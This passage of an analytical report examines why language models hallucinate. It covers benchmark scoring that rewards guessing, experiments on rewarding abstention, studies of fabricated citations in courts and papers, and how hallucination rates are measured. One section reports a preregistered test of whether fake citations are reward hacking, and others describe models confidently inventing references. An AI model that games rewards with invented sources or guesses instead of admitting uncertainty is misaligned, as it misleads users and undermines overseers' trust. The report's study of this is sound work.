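| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
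| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Subtracting the second column of scores from the first gives the error rates when the rule is not stated. The check reduced errors from 28% to 9% for Gemini, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok and from 30% to 20% for Claude. It also lowered each model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, because it sometimes withheld a correct answer. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, although it removed roughly two to four errors for every correct answer it withheld.

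When the question stated the rule, the check improved every model's score, both with no penalty and with a penalty of 1. Kalai and colleagues found the same with penalties of 3 and 9. Abstaining is pointless when there is no penalty, so in that case the researchers had the model pick the better answer when the two answers disagreed, instead of withholding one. This raised accuracy by one or two points, but it is not the same method that had lowered accuracy before.

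The penalty also matters more than the wording of the question. With a penalty of one, the check improved all four scores even when nobody told the models about the penalty. Telling them also helped, because it let them adjust without the check. This raised Grok's score from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the check did, but GPT-5 gained less from it than from the check.

All four models remained overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 and no check, their scores were negative, so they would have done better by never answering. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough.

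### Choosing models and training them

The scoring argument combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that accuracy scores influence which models and methods developers choose. The other is that rewarding accuracy during training makes a model guess more.

The *Nature* experiment supports the claim about selection only by showing what a developer would gain or lose. It does not document any developer rejecting a method because it lowered a benchmark score. OpenAI released the more cautious GPT-5-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so a small loss on one test is evidently not decisive. Still, Kalai and colleagues are probably right that developers use such scores throughout their work, including to choose training data and algorithms. Many such small choices could favour guessing even if no one intended it.

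A test that developers use only after training cannot change the model. OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Reinforcement learning can directly cause them if it uses the same scoring rule, because the score then determines how the model changes. In one common method, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable. If errors and abstentions both score zero, an abstention can never score above the average. Whenever a guess in the group happens to be right, abstentions score below the average, and training makes them less probable.

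Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, made the same point in IBM Think, the company's magazine. He compared reinforcement learning to giving a model a cookie for each right answer, which leaves it no reason to learn to say "I don't know".

### Evidence from abstention tests

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and some leave out necessary information. For example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog whose vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but does not mention the dog's weight. A good response would ask for the weight. The researchers counted requests for missing information, caveats and admissions of ignorance as abstentions.

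Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of models with published versions from each stage of post-training, to see which stages affected abstention. Fine-tuning on examples and then on data that ranked one answer above another mostly improved it. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then made it worse. This fits the claim that rewarding accuracy in training encourages guessing, although the researchers offer this explanation only as a hypothesis. But fine-tuning on examples also sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing context.

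The researchers also compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary chatbots those models were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have abstained, even on mathematics and science questions. In one test, the researchers removed information needed to solve mathematical problems, and models often invented it. Letting one model reason for longer improved its accuracy but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse.

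This comparison is weaker evidence about rewards than it appears, because the developers of both reasoning models had fine-tuned them on reasoning written by another model, and the loss could come from imitating it. The Tülu comparison tests reinforcement learning more directly. AbstentionBench also mostly covers questions that nobody could answer as asked, whereas a model that invents a birthday is answering a question that someone else could have answered correctly.

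### Rewarding "I don't know"

A more direct experiment is to change the reward for abstaining and see what the model learns. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with two small models, Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen (4 billion). The models answered four-option medical exam questions with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. The prompt told them to answer only if they were certain.

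A correct answer earned 1 point and an error lost 1 point. The researchers varied r, the reward for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the probability of being right is above (1 + r)/2, which gives the thresholds in the table.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8% / 48.6% / 6.6% | 65.4% / 27.3% / 7.3% |
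| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

A reward of −0.5 puts the threshold at 25%, which is also the chance of picking the right option at random. Abstaining therefore never raises the expected reward, just as under binary grading. Both models stopped abstaining altogether, despite the instruction to answer only if certain. This is the clearest sign that a reward can train a model to guess, although the models were small and the test contained only about 100 questions.

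The other rows show that the opposite incentive is hard to use well. With a reward of 0.3, Granite never answered. It evidently abstained too often, because with a reward of zero about 70% of its answers were correct, above the 65% threshold. The same reward of 0.3 worked better for Qwen, cutting its errors to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell by 17 percentage points, about one lost for every error avoided. Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without severely harming accuracy, which seems too favorable a reading of the Qwen result.

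Rewarding abstention failed in a different way on open-ended mathematics. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of these problems, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, a difficulty Goldberg had pointed out in 2023. Training still reduced errors from 54% to 34% because the model got better at mathematics, but it never abstained. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", it abstained on 39% of problems and was wrong on 26%, but it solved only 35%, compared with 66% after reinforcement learning alone.

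Jha and colleagues also tried matching the abstentions to the model's knowledge, by replacing the answers to questions it had got wrong with abstentions. The argument about imitation gives reason to expect this to work better than choosing the questions at random, but on mathematics it worked worse, with 21% of responses correct and 34% wrong. The researchers suspect that the method taught the model to abstain too often, since it abstained in about 60% of its responses after fine-tuning, compared with about 30% for the random method. The experiment therefore does not show that matching is a bad idea.

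### Objections to the scoring argument

Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, accepted that current tests put accuracy above everything else, but said on IBM's podcast that a model that always says "I don't know" is not very useful. Her worry is reasonable, since Granite did learn to abstain on every question. Users may well prefer a chatbot that attempts most questions, even if some of its answers are wrong, so a developer whose model is too cautious may lose them to a competitor.

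A model can still answer questions when errors are penalized. In the example with 100 questions, the careful model answers the 60 it knows. With a stated rule, a user who wants a guess can ask for one. But users rarely say how much an error would harm them, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The developer must still choose a default level of caution, which a better benchmark cannot determine.

A change in scoring would also achieve little if models could not tell when they were likely to be wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain helped, but doubted it would fix what they called a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty. On Humanity's Last Exam, which also has models state their confidence, most models in mid-2025 had calibration errors above 70%, meaning that their stated confidence was usually far from their actual accuracy.

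But poor estimates of confidence can still be useful for deciding when to abstain. GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, and in the *Nature* experiment, abstaining when two answers disagreed removed many errors from all four models. Kirichenko and colleagues themselves found that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a question, then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

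Benchmarks may also not fully explain why hallucination persists. Base models invent birthdays before they are evaluated on any benchmark, and people who compare answers tend to prefer confident ones regardless of what leaderboards reward. Kalai and colleagues also say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, even though most influential tests still use binary grading, so that incentive has evidently not stopped developers from making progress. Soule expects some hallucinations to remain under any benchmark and recommends separate tools that check a model's statements against evidence. IBM sells such technology, but her point does not depend on that.

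OpenAI writes in its post that hallucinations persist "partly" because evaluations set the wrong incentives. This claim is well supported, and it is more modest than the one some critics address. The experiments do not show how much hallucination would remain if every leaderboard changed its rules.

Developers could instead try to change pretraining, where the problem begins. Santosh Vempala told IBM Think that one option would be to penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong next token. He warned that this might make models worse overall, since researchers do not fully understand why the standard objective works so well. Changing a test's scoring is much easier and less risky.

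### The incentive was already familiar

Exam boards dealt with the same problem long before language models. The preprint lists several exams that penalise wrong answers or once did, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. On a multiple-choice test with five options, a quarter-point penalty for a wrong answer makes a blind guess worth nothing on average. Candidates know the rule, so they can decide when a guess is worthwhile.

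Engineers had the mathematics by 1970, when C. K. Chow published "On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff". Chow studied machines that sort patterns into classes, such as letters of the alphabet, and can reject a pattern instead of classifying it. The best rule is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold set by the penalties for errors and rejections. This is the same rule as answering only when p > L/(1 + L), and Kalai and colleagues cite Chow for it. They add two proposals, to state the penalty in the question and to use such scoring in the main benchmarks.

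Language researchers had also built abstention into a prominent test before GPT-2 appeared. SQuAD 2.0, published in 2018, consists of questions about short passages, and many of the questions can't be answered from the passage. A system earns credit for abstaining on those. If the passage does contain the answer, abstaining scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. The test therefore rewards a system for identifying unanswerable questions, but not for abstaining on answerable questions it would get wrong. A model that answers from memory needs to do both.

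In 2019, Godin and colleagues proposed training question-answering systems with separate rewards for correct answers, errors and abstentions. Jha and colleagues cite this as the precedent for their own experiment. By then, anyone designing a benchmark could have seen that accuracy alone favours guessing. To predict that this would help hallucination persist in chatbots, they would also have had to expect developers to keep grading by accuracy alone after millions of people began asking them for facts.

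## Fabricated citations as a hard case for the theory

References to publications that do not exist are among the easiest hallucinations to count, because a publication either exists or doesn't. They also pose a problem for the argument that language models hallucinate about facts that rarely appear in their training data.

### Why references are easy to invent

The fixed format of a reference makes each part easy to fill with something plausible. Suppose a model has narrowed a reference down to five likely first authors, five likely co-authors, ten titles, four journals and five years. These combine into 5,000 references that would all look right, of which perhaps only one exists. A model can therefore describe a field accurately and still get nearly every reference wrong. Small changes in wording, which often leave the meaning of ordinary prose intact, usually turn a real title into one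 that belongs to no article.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models to support 144 claims with references from memory. The models produced 17,443 references with well-formed fields, but the researchers could confirm the existence of at most 47.5% of any model's references. Their software often could not determine whether the others were real or invented, though a hand check of 100 references suggested that many of the undetermined ones were invented. When the prompt required publications from a particular date range, the share that existed fell steeply while the format stayed correct.

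Invented references that name real researchers also tend to name prolific ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, studied references in scientific papers that matched no known publication. Many of the named authors did not exist either. Those who did exist had published 68.8% more papers than the researchers named in comparable real references. Prominent researchers' names occur more often in the training text, so we would expect a model to give them a higher probability.

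### The difficulty in the *Nature* article

Kalai and colleagues note in their Methods section that references have been a prominent source of hallucinations, even though their lower bound on errors gives little reason to expect this. The bound depends on the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. That rate should be low for publications. Researchers want people to notice their work, so a publication usually appears several times, for example on the author's website, on a publication server and in other papers' reference lists.

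An error rate above the theorem's lower bound does not contradict the theorem, because the bound is only a minimum. But if the bound is 1% and a model invents 40% of its references, something other than singletons has to explain most of the errors.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor model could be the cause of fabricated citations. A neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database would, and learning theory has a category for errors that arise because a model represents something badly. The standard example of such an error is using a straight line to separate the points inside a circle from those outside it. The line will misclassify many points however much data is available.

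This answer mostly explains fabricated citations after the fact. For trigram models, Kalai and colleagues can calculate from the design alone that at least half of certain completions must be wrong. They offer no such calculation for references and instead infer from the errors that models represent references poorly. If models had rarely invented references, the low singleton rate would have explained that just as well.

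The answer could still yield predictions. If models invent references because they store them badly, a larger model trained on the same text should invent fewer. A more distinctive prediction is that models make more errors about references than about birthdays that appear equally often in the training data, because a reference contains far more arbitrary detail. Researchers with access to a model's training data could test this.

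Another possible answer is to count each pairing of a claim with a supporting article as a separate fact. Users often ask which article supports a claim, and even a famous article may appear beside that claim only once, or never, so the singleton rate could be high. This would explain why a model cannot name the right article, but not why it invents one when it could name a real, well-known article on the same subject.

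### Rates without web search

In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were invented. Both models are now long out of date.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers, asked 26 models to supply the missing reference without web search, and searched four bibliographic indexes for each title the models gave.

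Topaz and colleagues could not find the work named in 55.4% of 24,518 responses, or in 35.3% of those from the five models released in 2026. These rates don't show that newer models are worse than GPT-4, because the models in Walters and Wilder's study could choose which works to mention, while Topaz's had to fill a particular gap in a passage. Topaz and colleagues also did not check whether a real paper supported the passage, so a model could pass by naming any real paper.

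Individual models' fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. Opus's rate was low partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references. Only one other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined more than 3% of the time.

Even citations of real papers often contained false details. The table shows results for three models that usually cited a real paper with a working identifier.

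| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors correct, among those papers | Every checked detail correct, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Across all models, references to real papers with a working identifier had the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8%, but the right authors only 51.7%. Typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented. One possible reason is that writers often shorten a list of authors to the first name and "et al.", so the training text mentions first authors more often than co-authors. If so, frequency matters for each detail of a reference separately rather than for the publication as a whole. Topaz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

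Their results give the poor-model explanation some support. Among models from the same developer, the smallest always named the fewest real papers with working identifiers. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the share of such papers rose from 0.9% at 8 billion parameters to 12.9% at 235 billion. But the models may also have differed in training, and almost any theory would predict that a larger model remembers more.

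Copying is also an unlikely cause, based on this test. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was a fabricated one that someone had published. The models rarely reproduced any part of those references and usually made up different ones.

In 2023, Ayush Agrawal and colleagues, including Adam Kalai, tested whether models could detect their own invented references. They repeatedly asked a model who had written a work it had cited. The answers tended to agree only when the work was real. This fits other evidence that models can partly predict their own errors. The errors in author lists suggest a weakness in this check, since a real paper could look invented if the model recalled its co-authors only partly.

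### Rates with web search

A model that can search the web can copy a reference instead of recalling it. WebGPT's software saved its sources this way in 2021, but many later systems can still write URLs they never retrieved.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten systems with web search cited in answers to research questions. They counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, 3.0% to 13.3% of addresses were invented, depending on the system. Google's research agent, which searches in several steps and writes long reports, had the highest rate, while OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%.

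These rates cannot be compared with those of Topaz and colleagues. A real article may be cited with a false address, and a working address may lead to a page that does not support the claim. The archive is also incomplete, so some of the "invented" addresses may once have worked.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool for checking addresses, and the share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged. Checking whether a source exists is evidently much easier for a model than recalling one correctly, but checking helps only if the model acts on the result.

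### A preregistered test of reward hacking

In the explanations so far, an invented reference results from missing or badly stored knowledge. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether training encourages the behaviour. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to represent. If raters prefer answers with sources but do not check that the sources exist, training will reward an invented source as much as a real one.

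Naboulsi published the predictions and the planned analysis in May 2026, before collecting the answers. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine, with 300 in each of three groups:

- *Known works* exist and have many citations.
- *Obscure works* exist, but other works have cited them only 2 to 49 times.
- *Unanswerable requests* ask about works that do not exist. Automated searches screened out any request that resembled a real work too closely.

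Twelve openly available models answered every question. They came from three training sequences, two for Tülu 3 and one for OLMo 2, with a base model and three later post-trained models from each. Each question came in four versions. One had no extra instruction, one asked for at least two references, one said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong reference, and one asked for a long answer but did not mention sources.

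This produced 43,200 answers. Software looked up the references in bibliographic and legal databases, and a language model with web search reviewed those the software had not confirmed. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented reference, so answers without references counted as free of fabrication.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Post-training raises fabrication most for obscure works | Not supported. The rise was about as steep for known works |
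| Asking for references raises fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models | Supported. It rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models and fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models |
| Asking for references also raises fabrication in closed commercial models | Not tested |
| A model's internal activity distinguishes invented references from real ones | Supported only in an 8-billion-parameter model and with a probe trained on references. The planned 70-billion-parameter test did not take place |
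| A judge that sees only surface features of the references prefers post-trained answers | Supported. It preferred them in 85.8% of pairs |

Naboulsi designed the first prediction to separate ignorance from incentive. A model that cannot recall a work should behave similarly whether the work is obscure or nonexistent. Naboulsi expected that if training rewards fabrication, the two groups would differ and fabrication would rise most for obscure works. This reasoning is weak because a model that has not learned an obscure work may be unable to tell it from a nonexistent one. The honest answer is then "I don't know" in both cases, and an invented reference would look equally good to a rater who does not check. The failed prediction is therefore not strong evidence against reward hacking.

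Fabrication rose greatly with post-training, from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final models for obscure works. Most of the increase appeared after fine-tuning on example answers, before training on preferences. This timing fits the imitation argument better than an argument about rewards. In the imitation argument, a model learns to answer like people who know more than it does.

Only 5.3% of answers from OLMo 2's base model contained any reference, compared with 76.3% from the final version, so the base models' low fabrication rate does not show that their citations were reliable. The rise for known works also does not prove that models cited those works incorrectly, because an answer could cite the well-known work correctly and then invent a second reference.

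The clearest result is the effect of asking for references, since only the prompt changes. Length was not the main cause, though a longer answer has more room for invented references. Post-trained models fabricated references in 45.5% of answers when asked for a long answer and in 73.8% when asked for references. Telling models that uncertainty was better than a wrong reference reduced the share of answers containing references, across all the models, to 31.9%, from 67.7% without any extra instruction.

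Naboulsi later added three models. Asking for references still raised fabrication more in post-trained models, and the prediction about obscure works failed again. However, one of the added models, the base model Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained model: its fabrication rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for references. The fall in the other base models therefore doesn't hold for all base models.

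The surface-feature judge mainly favoured answers with more references. When two answers had the same number, it chose the post-trained one only 51.6% of the time, close to chance. A reward model that favoured answers with more sources would therefore favour the models that fabricated more. This shows how reward hacking could happen, but doesn't establish that it happened in these models.

The test of the model's internal activity adds to Agrawal and colleagues' findings. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones did no better than chance on references, but a probe trained on references scored the invented reference higher than the real one in 88.6% of random pairs. The model's internal activity therefore contained information that could distinguish the two, but the result does not show that the model could use it to avoid inventing references.

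Instruction-following alone could explain the main finding, without reward hacking. A model that has learned to follow instructions will supply two references when asked for two, even if it cannot look any up. Naboulsi accepts this and concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven. To decide between the explanations, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes too.

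The percentages are also rough. In a blind check of 150 references, about 78% of those labelled as invented were, and the process missed about 22% of the invented ones. Naboulsi did all the hand labelling alone, and the automated judge became stricter partway through. A correction for references that the software had wrongly confirmed also affected the results. Without it, fabrication in post-trained models still rose a lot, from 31.7% to 57.2%, when the prompt asked for references.

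### Courts and scientific papers

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the court sanctioned a New York lawyer who had submitted a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Varun Magesh and colleagues reported in 2025 that commercial legal research tools, which search a database of cases before answering, still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. These figures include other errors as well as invented cases.

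Zhao and colleagues argue that scientific papers are probably the best place to detect invented material, because indexes list most publications and editors and reviewers are supposed to read the manuscripts. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. A reference can fail to match an index for innocent reasons, such as a misspelt title or an unlisted source, so they counted only the unmatched references in excess of the rate before language models became common.

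By August 2025, this excess had reached 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN (social sciences and law), and 0.27% in PubMed Central (journal articles). The estimate for all of 2025, which assumes the trend continued to the end of the year, is 146,932 invented references across the four collections. The method cannot identify which references are invented, and it assumes that nothing else made references harder to match. The rate was higher in fields and papers with more signs of machine-written text, which supports that assumption.

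Most of the affected papers contained only a few unmatched references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of invented references passed arXiv's moderation. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained in those versions.

A second audit, which Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet*, counted 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from about 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026.

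The two audits agree on the direction but differ on the amount. Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years in the *Lancet* audit. Part of the difference probably comes from what each audit could detect. Topaz and colleagues describe their cases as invented titles paired with identifiers that lead to unrelated papers, so their method would miss an invented reference that had no identifier.

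Computer scientists make the same mistake. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from EMNLP 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

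### Whether anyone predicted invented references

Before Galactica, none of the best-known warnings about language models singled out invented references as a likely failure. Weidinger and colleagues came closest with a sample exchange that included an invented study, but they used it to illustrate a different risk. Meta's warning about Galactica mentioned ideas with few citations, but not invented papers.

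Koehn and Knowles published an early example in 2017, in which a translation system turned a film subtitle into an official-looking document title. But they were studying how translation systems handle unfamiliar text and had no reason to ask what such a system would do if someone requested a bibliography.

The simpler argument about format and contents, already available in 2018, would have been enough to predict fabricated citations, though the singleton theorem would not have led anyone to expect them. To predict the consequences, someone would also have had to expect lawyers and scientists to submit the citations without looking them up.

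## Whether scale and persistence came as a surprise

In the months after ChatGPT's release, journalists and audiences kept asking AI executives when chatbots would stop making things up. Their answers are useful evidence of what people expected because they have dates. But most were spoken remarks, and hardly any speakers said what would count as solving the problem.

### Forecasts after ChatGPT

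According to Turing Post's *Large language models are making things up*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought in 2023 that reinforcement learning with human feedback could reduce hallucination and eventually eliminate it. The article contrasted his view with that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who argued in his talks that year that models of this type could not be made reliable.

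Daniel (2023), in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says ‘hallucination problems’ still plague A.I. tech*, reported that Pichai considered hallucination unsolved and did not know why it happened. Pichai, Google's chief executive, was speaking in April 2023, just after the company launched its chatbot, Bard. He was acknowledging an existing problem, and his remarks are weak evidence of what specialists understood, since researchers had published good partial explanations by 2021.

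In June 2023, a professor in New Delhi asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about chatbots that hallucinate when they write recipes. Altman replied that OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years" (Fortune, 2023), that is, between December 2024 and June 2025. In the longer quotation in Inquirer Technology's *AI hallucination problem*, he added that by then "we won't still talk about these".

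The linguist Emily Bender disagreed in the same story. "This isn't fixable," she said, attributing the problem to a mismatch between the technology and its proposed uses. Her remark became the basis for a question on a play-money prediction market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* On 3 November 2025, traders put the probability at 8%. With only eight weeks left, that mostly shows they could see the problem was still there. The probability they gave in 2023 would be better evidence of what they had expected.

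Altman also questioned whether hallucination was wholly a fault. According to ITPro's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*, he said at a conference later in 2023 that much of the value of these systems was "heavily related to the fact that they do hallucinate", since databases already handle simple look-ups. This is a fair point about brainstorming, where a user wants new ideas, but hallucination does not help someone who asks for a date or a dosage.

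Raza Habib, a former Google AI researcher, made a similar point in April 2024, alongside a bolder forecast that Fortune headlined *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024). He said that models need to act as "conjecture machines" to create new knowledge, with some way of filtering their proposals afterwards. He also thought models could be useful without hallucination being solved. His forecast is hard to refute because "solvable" is a weaker word than "solved".

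Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was even vaguer, predicting in *Agents of action* that AI in 2025 would be "way smarter and more accurate". A model could meet that description and still regularly invent references.

### What a hallucination rate divides by

Testing these forecasts against measurements is harder than it sounds, because developers and testers divide the number of errors by different things.

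OpenAI has reported errors both as a share of a model's claims and as a share of its responses. Aigazine gives both figures for three versions of GPT-5, tested on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had another AI model with web access grade the responses.

| Model | Share of claims that were wrong | Share of responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
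| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The second column is several times higher because a response contains many claims. If a response made seven claims, each with an independent 1.1% chance of being wrong, it would have about a 7.5% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.989⁷). This is only a rough check, because real errors are not independent and a "major" error is a narrower category. The second column is the more relevant one for someone who wants to rely on a whole answer.

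Another common rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. It comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including taxation and Python software. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, uses it to find out what models know and what they do when they don't know. It defines the hallucination rate as

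wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In April 2026, Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* reported that OpenAI's new model had a hallucination rate of 86%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) confirms this figure and also reports an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model at the time.

GPT-5.5's 86% rate covers only the questions it did not answer correctly. Of every 100 questions, it got 57 right and about 37 wrong (86% of the remaining 43), and it gave partial answers or none to the other six. The benchmark's net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so it should be 57 − 37, or 20, which matches the score that Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed that month.

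Live in the Future also wrote that the model produced 1.51 false answers for every correct one. That ratio comes from dividing 86 by 57, but those figures have different denominators. The correct ratio is 37 divided by 57, or about 0.65.

The same arithmetic works for other models. The shares of all questions in the table are approximate, and most are calculated from the published rates and scores.

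| Model | Correct, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 40% | 38% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 39% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 36% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5.5 gave about the same number of wrong answers, although Grok 4 looks much safer in the last column. GPT-5.5 guessed on a larger share of the questions it could not answer, but there were fewer of those questions.

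The two measures can also move in opposite directions as a model improves, so someone could accurately report either an improvement or a serious decline. Suppose an old model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 300 wrong and abstains on 300. Its successor gets 700 right and 240 wrong, and abstains on 60. Wrong answers have fallen from 30% to 24% of all questions, but have risen from 50% to 80% of the questions the model did not answer correctly.

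For someone deciding how far to trust a model, the share of all questions is usually more useful, provided the questions resemble their own. The theory of hallucination is about whether a model guesses or abstains when it lacks an answer, and the share of missed questions is closer to measuring that. But it scores each model on a different set of questions, the ones that model missed, and a model that knows more has harder ones left over.

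A low rate does not mean that a model knows much, either. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the page, 1%, belonged to a model with only about a billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis. A model can get a rate that low by declining to answer nearly every question. AA-Omniscience also has no category for wrong answers that the model offered as guesses. Because it tests memory, it cannot be used to estimate how often a chatbot that searches the web makes errors.

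### Rates that rose in 2025

OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, near the end of Altman's two years. On PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test of questions about people, o4-mini hallucinated in 48% of its responses, three times as often as the older o1, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*. That puts o1 at about 16%. TheDayAfterAI News' *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* gives about 33% for o3.

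OpenAI offered partial explanations in its system card, the document it publishes about a model's tests and risks. It wrote that o4-mini was smaller and so had less knowledge of the world, and that the larger o3 made more claims overall, which led to more correct claims and more false ones. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand why.

This is the clearest sign of surprise from a developer. After OpenAI trained its models to reason at greater length, they did better at mathematics and programming but answered questions about people less reliably. The argument that rewarding accuracy encourages guessing would explain this decline, but OpenAI published that argument five months later. PersonQA covers only one kind of question, so the decline does not show that o3 was less truthful in general.

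The next major release seemed to reverse the trend. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, a reduction of about a quarter. Responses with at least one major factual error fell by 44%. These figures can't be compared with the earlier ones because they come from a different test with a different denominator. TheDayAfterAI News reports that OpenAI published no PersonQA result for GPT-5.

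Progress remained uneven. Both of OpenAI's rates rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then fell in GPT-5.2. In May 2026 OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant, the new default model in ChatGPT, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. Claimer, a site that assesses published claims, cautions that the figure comes from OpenAI's own evaluation set and that such results depend heavily on which prompts are chosen.

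### AA-Omniscience from late 2025 to late 2026

An outside benchmark gives more consistent results, though over a shorter period. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, all but three of the models it tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8 out of 100, on a scale where always answering "I don't know" scores zero.

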